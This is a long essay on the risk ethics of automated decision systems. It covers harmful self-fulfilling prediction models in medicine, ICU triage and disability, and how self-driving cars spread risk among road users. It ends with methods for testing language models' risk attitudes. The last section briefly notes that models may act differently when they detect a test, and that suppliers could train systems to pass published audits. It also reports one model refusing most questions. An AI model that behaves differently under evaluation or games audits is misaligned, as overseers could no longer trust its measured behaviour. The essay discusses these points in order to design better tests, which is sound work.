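*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) explains how accurate models can harm patients when they guide treatment. In its example, a hospital gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients a model expects to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who lose the treatment die sooner, as the model predicted, so the model gets better at discriminating between short and long survival even though the policy harms them.

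The study also considers a hospital that used to give everyone the same treatment and now treats people according to a calibrated model. It proves that if the model is still calibrated after the change, the change can't have improved anyone's chances, because any change in treatment that affected survival would have made the old predictions wrong. A model that prompts doctors to save people will also look less accurate afterwards. A hospital that judges models only by their accuracy could therefore keep harmful models and scrap useful ones.

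Retraining a model on outcomes that its own predictions influenced can make it too pessimistic. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital with a life-support machine that adds oxygen to the blood. The hospital refuses the machine to anyone with less than a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure, so they don't get the machine and they die. After retraining on those deaths, the model predicts 0% for the next such patients. Even if the technology has improved enough to save them, the records can't show it because no similar patients were treated.

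The problem is worst for groups that have had poor care in the past. Their low survival rates partly reflect that care, and a centre that treats the rates as facts about the patients themselves will again give those groups less help.

Both papers recommend testing such models in trials that randomly assign some hospitals or teams to use them. They also recommend predicting what would happen under each possible treatment, which the Sacco method already does for each departure time. These predictions still need data, because a centre that never moves people like C first can't check its estimate for them. Drawing lots when two casualties have almost equal gains would provide some of the missing evidence with little loss of life.

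### Rationing intensive care

The Covid-19 pandemic raised the question of how hospitals that might run out of ventilators could maximise the number of survivors. *Validation of a pre-established triage protocol for critically ill patients* estimates how a French protocol would have affected 225 patients if intensive care had stayed full. The protocol sorts patients into priority groups on arrival and again after about ten days.

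| Who would lose intensive care | Avoidable deaths among them | Other people saved | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lowest-priority group | 32 | 60 | 28 |
| Everyone outside the top group | 52 | 92 | 40 |

The second policy saves 12 more people than the first, but 20 more patients die who would otherwise have lived. Someone who adds up lives will prefer the second policy, while someone who sides with Taurek can answer that none of the 52 got anything in return.

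The usual defence of triage is that an emergency changes what doctors owe each patient. *The Simple Triage Scoring System (STSS) successfully predicts mortality* accepts that directing resources where they do the most good may infringe individual rights, but holds that the wellbeing of society comes first. A more persuasive defence is one Taurek accepts in the case of the Coast Guard captain, that people who don't know which group they will be in can all agree to saving the larger number.

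Many disabled people, however, know that such a rule is likely to count against them. In 2020, disability groups complained to the US health department about Alabama's ventilator plan, which named severe intellectual disability as a reason to withhold a ventilator, and the state withdrew the plan. After similar objections, England's clinical guidance body told doctors not to apply a frailty score to younger people with stable long-term disabilities.

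Excluding everyone with a diagnosis such as intellectual disability is hard to defend even if the only goal is to maximise survivors, because many of them are as likely to survive as anyone else. Rules that count life-years or quality of life raise the problems discussed earlier about choosing what to count. A planner can avoid those problems by counting only whether patients survive their present illness.

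A triage score can underestimate a patient's chance of survival if it counts a disability as an injury. Suppose a man who was already paralysed is shot, and his breathing and pulse earn three points on the Sacco score. He gets no points for movement, so his total is 3, while someone with the same wound who could move normally would score 7. His estimated chance of survival is therefore 7% instead of 54%, and if the journey to hospital takes 90 minutes, he drops from the top of the list to near the bottom. Responders can prevent this by scoring him against his normal abilities.

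The hardest case is a disability that lowers someone's chance of survival. Suppose one patient has a 60% chance with a ventilator, another has 50% because of a disability, and neither would survive without it. Drawing lots saves 0.05 fewer people on average than always choosing the first. Defenders of maximising say that this loses lives, including those of disabled people, for a fairness that no survivor will notice. Critics reply that always choosing the first patient denies the second any chance of survival because of an existing disadvantage.

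A lottery seems reasonable when two patients' chances of survival differ by only ten percentage points, since the estimates are rarely that accurate. When one patient has a 90% chance and the other 10%, a lottery would save 0.4 fewer lives on average than treating the first patient, which is much harder to justify. *A model-based evaluation of the efficacy of COVID-19 social distancing* also considers a waiting list and giving everyone the same imperfect care. A waiting list avoids judging people's prospects, but it favours those who fall ill early or live near a hospital.

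Reassessing patients is more troubling than the first triage decision because it can mean taking a ventilator from someone who is using it. Many doctors and families see withdrawing a ventilator as different from withholding one, but a planner that counts only survivors treats them the same. A hospital that wants to rule out withdrawal therefore has to add that to the objective as a separate constraint.

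### What operators may override

The EU's AI Act classes software that dispatches emergency services or triages emergency patients as high-risk. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, the people overseeing this software must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. The service using it will still have to decide which reasons justify doing so.

Correcting a fact should always count as a valid reason to override the software. An operator may know that a bridge has closed or that a casualty was paralysed before the accident, and the software can then calculate a new plan. A triage score may also miss important facts. Navin and colleagues report that among US Navy and Marine casualties with normal breathing, pulse and movement, medics had tagged 28% as minimal, 25% as delayed and 22% as immediate, and left the rest untagged. The medics may have seen serious wounds that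 the score ignores, or they may have been inconsistent. If operators had to record their reasons for an override, the service could tell which explanation was right.

The service should decide in advance how much a life-year or a fair chance is worth and publish the answer. It shouldn't leave these values to each dispatcher, for the same reason that it shouldn't leave them the risk setting. The software can also show how much an override would lower the expected number of survivors. Moving C instead of D, for instance, lowers it by 0.20. An operator who thinks C's chances are better than the estimate should correct the estimate. An operator who accepts the estimate should move C only if the published rules give a reason that outweighs that loss.

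## How self-driving vehicles spread risk among road users

Triage software usually chooses among people who are already hurt, whereas a self-driving car affects the much smaller risks faced by people who are still unharmed. In an example from Thoma, a self-driving car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway is approaching someone who is stumbling at the roadside. A car with two passengers is coming up behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the person at the roadside. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills both passengers in the other car. The self-driving car's own passenger is safe either way.

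Staying in the lane has a 0.003 probability of killing one person, which is 0.003 expected deaths. Changing lanes has a 0.001 probability of killing two people, which is 0.002 expected deaths, so a risk-neutral car changes lanes. Thoma thinks many people would stay in the lane, even after reflection, to rule out killing two people.

Suppose a catastrophe-averse car counts a double death as w single deaths. Changing lanes then scores 0.001w, compared with 0.003 for staying, so the car stays in its lane if w is above 3. The weight w is 4 if the car squares the number of deaths or follows the steeper of the frequency-number limits that safety regulators use, so it would stay in its lane under either rule.

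The formulas that make a rescue centre choose the certain rescue at Accident 1 need very different settings here.

| Formula | The centre takes the certain rescue | The car stays in its lane |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths raised to a power | Power above 2.26 | Power above 1.58 |
| Mean and λ × variance | λ above 0.22 | λ above 0.995 |
| Buchak's rule with r(p) = p^c | c above 1.58 | c above about 480 |
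| Tail average | Less than the worst 75% of cases | Less than the worst 0.2% of cases |

Buchak's rule hardly affects the car's choice because both options have more than a 99% chance that nobody dies. Near p = 1, p^c is almost a straight line, so the rule multiplies both risks by about c and leaves their order unchanged. Omar, the cautious dispatcher, had a c of 2.15. If a designer measured his attitude with rescue gambles and built it into a car, the car would be practically risk neutral.

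Concern for individuals also favours changing lanes, because staying exposes the person at the roadside to a 0.3% risk, while changing exposes each passenger to only 0.1%. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) recommends that the weight on a life rise steeply as death becomes more likely. If the car squares each person's risk and adds up the results, staying in the lane scores 4.5 times as badly as changing, although its expected deaths are only 1.5 times as high.

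Over 100,000 independent cases, always staying in the lane would kill 300 people on average, and always changing lanes would kill 200. The chance that changing lanes kills more people is about 0.01%. But if the true chance of a crash from behind is 0.15% instead of 0.1%, changing lanes has no advantage, however many cars do it. A manufacturer would need more than 10,000 recorded cases to tell those two rates apart.

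### Risk in everyday driving

Few cars will face this exact choice, but all of them constantly face milder versions. A car overtaking a cyclist can leave a wider gap, which lowers the cyclist's risk but brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. Driving faster saves the passenger time but puts pedestrians at some risk. Pulling out at a junction instead of yielding puts part of the risk on whoever has to brake. If a manoeuvre has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, a fleet that repeats it a million times will kill one person on average.

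Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, describe patents in which carmakers consider how their vehicles spread risk among road users. In some, from Google and later Waymo, the car compares actions by their expected harm, the usual risk-neutral default. Another Google patent lets a car move away from a truck for its own safety, even if that brings it closer to a small car on the other side.

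### A planner with explicit weights

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, published software that makes these trade-offs explicit. It repeats four steps as the car drives:

1. The planner generates many possible trajectories. For each one, it estimates every road user's risk, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm to that person.
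2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity. A trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk drops to a lower level, and the planner considers it only if nothing better is available.
3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the best available level. The cost normally combines risk, comfort and progress towards the destination, but if no trajectory is fully valid, only risk counts.
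4. The car follows the trajectory with the lowest cost for one time step, then plans again.

The collision probabilities come from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a formula fitted to the chance of serious injury in US crash records. It depends mainly on how suddenly the crash changes a person's speed:

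Change in A's speed = (B's mass ÷ combined mass) × speed of A relative to B

If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by 47 km/h and the car's by 3 km/h. The formula also includes the point of impact and whether a vehicle body protects the person, but not age, sex or damage to property.

The planner scores a whole trajectory by its highest risk at any moment. A trajectory that brings the car close to a cyclist for an instant therefore gets the same score as one that keeps it equally close for longer.

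The risk part of the cost is a weighted sum of three terms, minus a discount:

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Total risk | The average risk across all road users |
| Equality | The average gap between the risks of each pair of road users |
| Worst-off | The greatest possible harm to anyone, whatever its probability, raised to a power γ |
| Responsibility discount | Part of the risk to people who helped to cause the danger |

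For example, suppose a car can pass a cyclist closely or leave a wide gap. The risks below are in ten-thousandths.

| Manoeuvre | Own car | Cyclist | Oncoming car | Average risk | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass | 1 | 6 | 1 | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| Wide pass | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If total risk is the only term, the planner passes closely. Adding the equality term reverses this choice if that term's weight is more than a tenth of the weight on total risk.

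The worst-off term is harder to balance against the others because equal weights don't give the terms equal influence. Average risks and gaps are a few ten-thousandths here, while a possible harm could be 0.5. An exponent γ of about 12 reduces 0.5 to about 0.0003, but it reduces a harm of 0.9 only to 0.28.

The responsibility discount applies to people who break traffic rules and, to a small extent, to all motor vehicles because of their mass. The published formula averages total risk over road users but does not average the discount. As written, with four road users, any discount above 25% would lower the cost of trajectories that put the responsible person in more danger. This is probably a notation error, since Geisslinger and his co-authors say they chose the weight to prevent that, but the formula is worth checking before coding the planner from the paper.

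The formulas also count vehicles instead of the people in them. In Thoma's case, the planner would compare a 0.3% risk to one road user with a 0.1% risk to another, so on risk alone it would change lanes. It would do the same if the other car held five passengers, even though changing lanes would then kill 0.005 people on average and staying would kill 0.003.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. They gave all the terms equal weight except responsibility, which they left out because the simulated road users didn't react to the car.

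Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner put other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at much lower risk than the selfish planner did. The car's own risk was similar under both. The simulated accidents support this less clearly, since total harm to other road users was about the same under both planners. There were few accidents to compare, and the risk figures come from the same model whose estimates the planner was minimising.

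The paper leaves the weights and the maximum risk to public agreement rather than recommending values. It suggests that countries or even individual users might use different values, which raises the objections to adjustable settings again.

### What later work has changed

In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in the same journal. They objected that some of its principles were taken out of context and can directly oppose each other, according to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026). In the overtaking example, total risk and equality conflict in this way. A weighted sum can handle such conflicts, but someone has to justify the weights.

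Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the same harm formula and the first three terms to train a simulated car by reinforcement learning on recorded American traffic. They then tested it in 75 new scenarios. These are the average risks under their strictest limit, along with those of a car trained without any risk cost:

| Whose risk the training counted | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
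|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| The car's own | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Everyone's | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Training the car to reduce only its own risk still achieved about nine-tenths of the reduction in other people's risk that came from counting everyone's. This makes sense because avoiding a collision also protects whoever the car would have hit. The objective still mattered in some situations. On a narrow road with a queue of oncoming traffic, the car trained without a risk cost tried to squeeze past a cyclist, while the one trained to count everyone's risk stayed behind.

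A fair objective doesn't guarantee that the trained car will follow it, because the training method also matters. Without a technique that replays rare dangerous moments more often, training the car on everyone's risk left other road users slightly worse off than training it on only its own risk (0.165 compared with 0.154).

Tolksdorf and colleagues instead criticize the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues for estimating everyone's risk from the car's own point of view. A driver who doesn't notice a self-driving car in the blind spot may be in more danger than that car's predictions suggest. Their own planner therefore also estimates how unsure other road users are about what the car will do. At a merge, the car takes a narrow gap if the others can predict its movements and waits for a wider one if they can't.

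In 683 simulated scenarios, averaging both points of view raised the car's own risk by 7–9% compared with a selfish planner and lowered each other road user's risk by 8–22%. Considering only the other road users' point of view worked worst overall, because it put the car in much more danger and often reduced the others' risk little more than averaging did. The study's main weakness is that the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because good models of it don't exist yet. The simulated drivers also never reacted to the car.

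### What people choose when a crash is only possible

Krügel and Uhl asked 1,807 Germans to position a self-driving car between two other vehicles, using a slider with 99 steps. Any collision would kill everyone involved, and the middle position had the lowest overall chance of one. When the other vehicles held one person each, participants left the car in the middle. When one vehicle held more people, they moved the car away from it by about two steps per extra person, or nearly nine steps when one vehicle held five people and the other held one.

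Participants' attitude to risk is hard to infer from this. If each step away from a vehicle lowers the chance of hitting it by a fixed percentage, a nine-step shift minimises expected deaths when that percentage is about 9%. A higher percentage would mean participants gave the fuller vehicle more weight than minimising expected deaths requires, and a lower one would mean they gave it less. They saw the probabilities only as bars on a screen, so they could hardly have calculated the best position.

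The results were similar when participants imagined themselves inside the self-driving car. In a follow-up, 99 of 108 people knew that the middle was the safest place for them, so most participants in the main study probably understood that they were accepting extra risk for others. In earlier surveys in which someone was certain to die, people approved of cars that sacrifice a passenger to save more lives but wanted their own car to protect them. Accepting a tiny extra risk is much easier than accepting certain death, and easier still when the risk is hypothetical, as in a survey.

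In the Moral Machine, the best-known study in which the outcomes are certain, people around the world chose who should die in an unavoidable crash. Li and Okhrin note that the answers varied widely between cultures, for instance on favouring younger pedestrians over older ones. In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025), almost 11,000 people in eight countries gave very similar answers about distributing risk, and the vast majority did more than minimise the chance of an accident.

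Some of the difference probably comes from the questions, since choosing victims by age invites more disagreement than choosing a safe distance. When the outcomes are certain, people also can't accept a slightly higher chance of a collision in return for a less deadly one, which is the choice a car makes whenever it picks a position in its lane.

In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) report four experiments in which people programmed a car to save either five pedestrians or its driver in a crash. Most chose the pedestrians, but the perceived risk of injury affected their choices.

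None of these experiments tests Thoma's conjecture that many people would stay in the lane to avoid a double death. Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?* reports on a study whose title includes the phrase "a preference for defaults in moral judgments under risk and uncertainty". If staying in the lane is the default, people may choose it even if they don't especially care about avoiding a double death. Researchers could test this by swapping the dangers, so that staying in the lane threatens the two passengers and changing lanes threatens the single person.

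### German and European guidance

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published 20 rules in 2017. For unavoidable accidents, it prohibits distinguishing between people by features such as age or sex and offsetting victims against one another. But it says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, and that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who aren't involved. A 2021 German law prohibits weighing lives by personal characteristics but doesn't mention the number of lives.

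These rules are difficult to apply to Thoma's case. Changing lanes sounds like acceptable general programming because it reduces expected deaths, but it also sounds like offsetting victims because it moves danger from one person to two others. The rule about uninvolved people seems to support changing lanes, since the person at the roadside isn't in a vehicle.

An expert group for the European Commission made 20 recommendations on self-driving vehicles in 2020. The group treats crash dilemmas as an extreme case of ordinary risk management. One recommendation is that cars adapt their behaviour around vulnerable road users, and another addresses how cars continuously distribute risk in pursuit of safety and equality. Neither specifies how to weigh one death against two.

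Regulations for approving vehicles mostly address how much risk is acceptable overall. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that UN and EU rules require the absence of "unreasonable" risk, while a German ordinance sometimes seems to require no risk at all, a standard no moving car could meet. *Risk Management Core* (2023) adds that a single risk may have to meet several acceptance criteria, and that how society handles combinations of risks is still an open question.

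### Swerving or braking

The lawyer Lando Kirchmair and the philosopher Norbert Paulo argue in a 2025 book, *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, that society has to decide whom cars should save. They think regulators should consider both moral theory and public opinion, and write rules that programmers can turn into code. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reviews the book from an engineering perspective.

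Paulo and Kirchmair would allow a car to swerve towards a smaller group to save a larger one, but they wouldn't allow sacrificing a person as a means of saving others. In their example, an empty car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to steer a small self-driving car into its path, killing the passenger.

Hölzer replies that philosophers have never agreed on why the first is permissible and the second isn't. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose work made the contrast famous, later gave up the view that a bystander may redirect a trolley towards one person to save five. Hölzer also thinks the book assumes cars can drive anywhere, while real systems work only in the conditions they were designed for. He concludes that cars should brake by default instead of taking evasive action.

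Braking is simpler to specify and test than choosing between groups, and it doesn't steer the car towards anyone new. But it still distributes risk, because hard braking endangers people in the vehicle behind. A strict default to braking would also keep the car in its lane when swerving is much safer for everyone.

In Thoma's case, a designer could compare braking in the lane with the other two options. If braking reduced the risk to the person at the roadside from 0.3% to less than 0.2% without endangering anyone else, even a risk-neutral car would brake rather than change lanes.

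## Testing the risk attitude of a finished system

A rescue centre can behave as if it had a different objective from the one its designers wrote, because training only brings a system close to the written objective. Suppose the centre scores one point per life saved, but has learned to underestimate the value of going to Accident 2 by 10%. It then goes there only when the chance of saving the three people is above 37%, instead of 33%, and an observer would call it slightly risk averse. Training in a simulator that produces too many failures has the same effect.

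A language model that advises dispatchers has no such objective to inspect. Its developers train it to predict text and then to give answers that people or automatic graders rate highly, and neither step specifies how to compare saving one person for certain with a chance of saving three. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) point out in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* that nobody explicitly designs these models to maximise expected payoff. Asking a model to describe its risk attitude is no substitute for observing its choices, because the description may not match them.

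### A test in six steps

The tester gives the system the rescue case repeatedly, changing one thing at a time. Each question should state every possible outcome for all four people, and half the runs should list the options in reverse order. A planner that always gives the same answer to the same question needs to be asked each question only once. A language model's answers vary, so Mikaelson and colleagues asked theirs each question 50 times. They fitted a curve to the share of answers that chose the sure option and took the point where the curve crossed 50% as the switching point. With 50 answers, the standard error of each share is at most about seven percentage points.

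1. Vary the chance of success at Accident 2 from 5% to 100% in steps of five points. A risk-neutral system, which switches at one third, goes to Accident 1 at 30% and to Accident 2 at 35%.
2. Swap "saved" for "die". Accident 1 now means exactly three deaths, and Accident 2 means a chance of exactly one death and otherwise four. The switching point shouldn't move.
3. Multiply all the numbers by 100. The switching point should stay the same for a risk-neutral system and for most of the cautious formulas, but exponential utility pushes it to almost 100%. If the specification asks for more caution in large disasters, the tester checks that the shift is the intended size.
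4. Offer one call with a 50% chance, then ask for a single policy for 100 such calls. A risk-neutral system gambles both times. Most cautious formulas that refuse one gamble accept a hundred, but exponential utility refuses them all.
5. Include a dominated option. The choice is between saving exactly one person and saving that person with an extra 10% chance of saving ten more. Every system should take the extra chance. One that subtracts λ times the variance fails if λ is above 0.11.
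6. Compare different victims with the same victims. Three people are now at a single accident, and the team can save one of them, chosen by lot, or gamble on saving all three. A system that scores totals switches where it did in step 1. A system that follows the strongest individual claim switches at one third, because any higher chance is better for each person than the lot.

In the table, the risk-averse system switches at 60%, like Omar.

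| Test | Risk neutral | Risk averse | Strongest claim | Merely inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching point, different victims | 33% | 60% | 100% | Varies between runs |
| Switching point, same victims | 33% | 60% | 33% | Varies between runs |
| "Die" instead of "saved" | No change | No change | No change | Changes |
| All numbers × 100 | No change | No change, or near 100% | No change | Changes unpredictably |
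| Policy for 100 calls at 50% | Gamble | Usually gamble | Certain rescue | Either |
| Takes the dominated option | Never | Only if it penalises variance | Never | Sometimes |

A real system may mix these patterns. If it switches at 80% with different victims and at 60% with the same victims, the gap between 33% and 60% reflects risk aversion, and the gap between 60% and 80% probably reflects concern for the lone victim.

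A system that always gambles more when the question mentions deaths is predictable once the tester knows the wording, so the tester should report a separate switching point for each version. Circular preferences are a different kind of inconsistency. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes a test in which five models judged which of two moral violations was worse, and their judgments often fitted no ranking. A tester can run a similar check with the flooded cave by offering the system each pair of options from the pump, the lot and the rescue of Carl.

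A chance of exactly one third is a poor test on its own, because a risk-neutral system may choose either accident. The tester can allow "either" as an answer, but *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of choices between transplant patients, reports that language models lack the indecision people show in such dilemmas.

The tests should also cover the odds the system will meet in use. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even gambles and say that rare, extreme outcomes need further study. In Thoma's driving case, each option has more than a 99% chance that nobody dies, so a test with even gambles could miss how the system treats small chances of death.

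### Measurements with money and points

Most experiments on language models use money, and many models are close to risk-neutral on simple gambles. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, gave nine models choices between a sure amount and a 50–50 gamble, with stakes from £0.20 to £12. Five of the models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its average payoff was higher than the sure amount and at most 10% of the time when it was lower. GPT-4o-mini took the gamble 54% of the time even when its average was lower. When the averages were equal, most models usually took the sure amount. The models' loss aversion ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, where 1 means that losses and gains count equally and people typically score about 2.

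The type of training seems to matter. Ge and colleagues compared the choices of 20 models and 360 people, also between gambles for money. Models trained to reason chose much like an expected-payoff maximiser, and were affected little by the order of the options or by whether they were worded as gains or losses. Conversational models were sensitive to both. Comparisons between open models that differ mainly in training suggest that mathematical reasoning causes the difference, though the experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles.

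Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are steadier because they more often calculate a gamble's average value and act on it. The researchers tested 37 rewrites of one gamble and 31 versions with an added sentence. The switching points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly moved. Claude Opus 5's moved by about 0.9 tokens on a gamble worth 10 tokens on average, even after the most extreme fifth of the versions was excluded. The paper's own figures therefore show that Opus 5 was less stable than the others, although the researchers call it more stable in the text.

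Some models were also more cautious when playing for a person than for themselves. Opus 5 treated the gamble as worth 9.1 tokens when it played for itself and 8.0 when it played for a human, and Kimi K3's values were 9.6 and 7.8. GPT-5.6 Sol treated the two cases the same. A test for dispatch software should therefore specify who bears the outcome.

The story around a choice can change which option a model takes, even when all the options have the same expected value. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* reports a 2025 experiment in which five models faced seven scenarios about business, careers, sport and international conflict. Each scenario offered half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point or a 25% chance of two. The points stood for things like market share or territory, not money or lives. In a tied championship game, the models took the safe option 89% of the time. When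 their team was 15 points behind, they took the riskiest option 86% of the time. The pattern reversed in the career scenario, where the models took the safe option 87% of the time when the story stressed losses and 42% when it stressed gains.

The sports result is weaker evidence of a wording effect than it looks, because being 15 points behind is a different situation from being level. Half a point is of little use to a team that far behind.

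The experiment also presented the options to GPT-4o and o3 as bare mathematics. This prompt specified a linear value function and asked for the action with the highest expected value, so indifference was the correct answer, and the models gave it in 396 of 400 trials. When they had to choose, they tended to take the risk-free option, but that only broke a tie. The mathematical version therefore provides little evidence about their risk attitudes, although the experimenter, Kenneth Payne, concludes from it that the bias lies in the language of the scenarios.

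### Comparisons with people

A model that acts as a user's proxy has to predict how cautious that user is. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, tested whether models can do this, using questions about money lotteries that 1,307 people in four cities had already answered. They gave GPT-4o and o1-mini each person's age, gender, education, income and city, and asked each model to answer as that person. They then estimated r in the utility function x^(1−r)/(1−r), where r = 0 means risk neutrality and higher values mean more risk aversion.

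| City | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Although the prompt told the models to focus on differences in expected value, they exaggerated people's caution everywhere except Hong Kong, where o1-mini understated it.

The language of the prompt also affected r. For Nanjing, GPT-4o's r rose from 0.36 in English to 0.95 in Chinese. If a designer used those values in the rescue case, the switching point would move from 49% to 95%. The values above 1 can't sensibly be used there, because the formula would give saving nobody a score of minus infinity, and the centre would refuse any gamble that could fail.

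*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, published in July 2026, separates a model's rating of danger from its response. Six models and 100 people flew a simulated drone, triaged patients and invested money. In each task, they rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed on a five-step scale from cautious to bold. At similar danger ratings, Grok 4 made its most common decision 80% of the time, the lowest share of any model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so nearly 100% of the time, the highest.

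The models other than Grok 4 ranked in the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the drone ranking correlated only weakly with the others (0.33, not statistically significant), so a buyer can't assume that a model careful with money will also be careful with a vehicle.

The triage task involved rating the urgency of one invented patient, with no choice between numbers of lives, although it sounds closest to the rescue case. Its scoring also penalised underrating urgency more than overrating it, so a cautious answer could reflect the scoring rather than the system's risk attitude.

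Risk-neutral behaviour can also look strange. In one task in Li, Zhang and colleagues' *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), players bet points on which colour of box hid a coin. People bet more as the odds improved from 6:4 to 9:1, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% of their points throughout. If players win or lose the amount they bet, a risk-neutral player should bet as much as possible whenever the odds are favourable, though the study treats the models' betting as rigid.

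### Measurements with lives

Fewer studies ask models about lives. DARPA's triage dataset does, but only eight of its scenarios test risk aversion. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models a version of Tversky and Kahneman's epidemic problem with the original numbers and odds, along with similar questions about money, equipment and forest. The models answered without a reasoning step.

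Across the four topics together, the share of sure choices was between 27 and 79 percentage points lower when the wording stressed losses. In other runs, the models could first open two to four cards with details about the programmes. These are the results for the outbreak in those runs:

| Model | Sure programme, "200 saved" | Sure programme, "400 will die" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 73% |
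| GPT-4o | 99% | 66% |
| Qwen3 235B | 100% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 81% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 44% |

Incomplete wording may explain much of this effect in people, but it is a less likely explanation here, because in at least 90% of the runs with three or four cards, the models had opened a card stating that the sure programme leaves 400 people unsaved. Most of the cards also counted against the gamble, so it is hard to tell how large the effect would be with neutral information.

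The bigger problem is that both programmes save 200 people on average. A risk-neutral model could choose either, so the wording may only be breaking a tie. A model whose switching point moved from 33% to 34% would produce the same table as one whose switching point moved from 33% to 60%, but only the larger shift would matter much to a rescue centre. The first two steps of the test can tell these models apart because they vary the odds in both wordings.

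Rewording the same odds can also change a model's medical advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested this with wordings such as a 60% chance that a treatment works and a 40% chance that it doesn't. According to Chandramouli and Gernand's summary, the wording changed the recommendation in about a third of matched sets of high-stakes questions, mostly to or from "uncertain". Rewriting the probabilities in a standard form reduced the effect. A dispatch centre could standardise its wording by having software write each question from a fixed template instead of passing on whatever a dispatcher types.

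### Whether answers predict actions

All these results come from models' answers in tests, but a dispatcher needs to know what the system will do on a call. Mikaelson and colleagues don't guarantee that a model's answers will match its actions. They cite two studies in which models' stated preferences didn't correlate strongly with their behaviour as agents, and another in which models could often tell they were being tested.

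A model can also give inconsistent answers to different kinds of question. *Rationality Check!* (2025) reports that models express extreme concern about risks of every kind, including extreme sports, but often don't show the same concern when asked about taking them. Marks and Vollberg asked models to choose between gambles and to rate how a gain or loss would feel. The models rated £12 little better than a few pounds when they rated outcomes one at a time, but their ratings rose almost in proportion to the money when they rated outcomes together. Neither set of ratings reliably explained the models' choices better than the amounts of money did.

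A model may also refuse to choose. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. On one question about how much independence an AI should have, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first.

The best remedy is to test the whole system in the software that will run it, with its maps, tools and usual instructions. The tester can insert the rescue cases among ordinary simulated calls, so the system is less likely to treat them as a test. The centre can then run the system alongside human dispatchers for some months, recording where it would have sent each team without acting on it. Real calls rarely involve a clean choice between one person and three, so finding a switching point this way will take time. But the trial can expose large mistakes, such as a system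 that gambles in every written question but never on a live call.

### What to document

Mikaelson and colleagues propose a risk profile for each model with three parts: how cautious it is on average, how much that changes between subjects, and whether it switches sharply or gradually. For a rescue centre, the record also has to cover what the designers chose. Here is an invented example for a centre that uses Buchak's rule:

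| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| What the score counts | One point for each person who survives the emergency |
| Formula and setting | r(p) = p^1.2, applied to each call separately |
| Intended switching point | 40% for three people against one certain rescue |
| Measured switching points | 41% for "saved", 42% for "die", 40% with the same victims |
| Who chose the setting, and why | The regional authority, with its published reasons |
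| What the tests didn't cover | Chances of success below 5% |
| What the tests covered | Software and model versions, instructions, language and date |

Dispatchers and the public need to know the switching point more than the formula. Few people can tell what an exponent of 1.2 implies, but anyone can understand, and object to, a rule that sends the team to the three people only if the chance of saving them is above 40%.

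Auditors need the exact questions and the raw answers to repeat the test. They should also keep some of their own questions secret, since a supplier could otherwise train the system to pass the published ones.

The centre should repeat the test whenever the model, the instructions or the language changes. It should also retest at regular intervals, because suppliers can alter a model that they run on their own servers. Suppose an update moves the switching point from 40% to 50%. On a call with a 45% chance of saving the three, the team would go to Accident 1, and the centre would save 0.35 fewer people on average than under its published policy.
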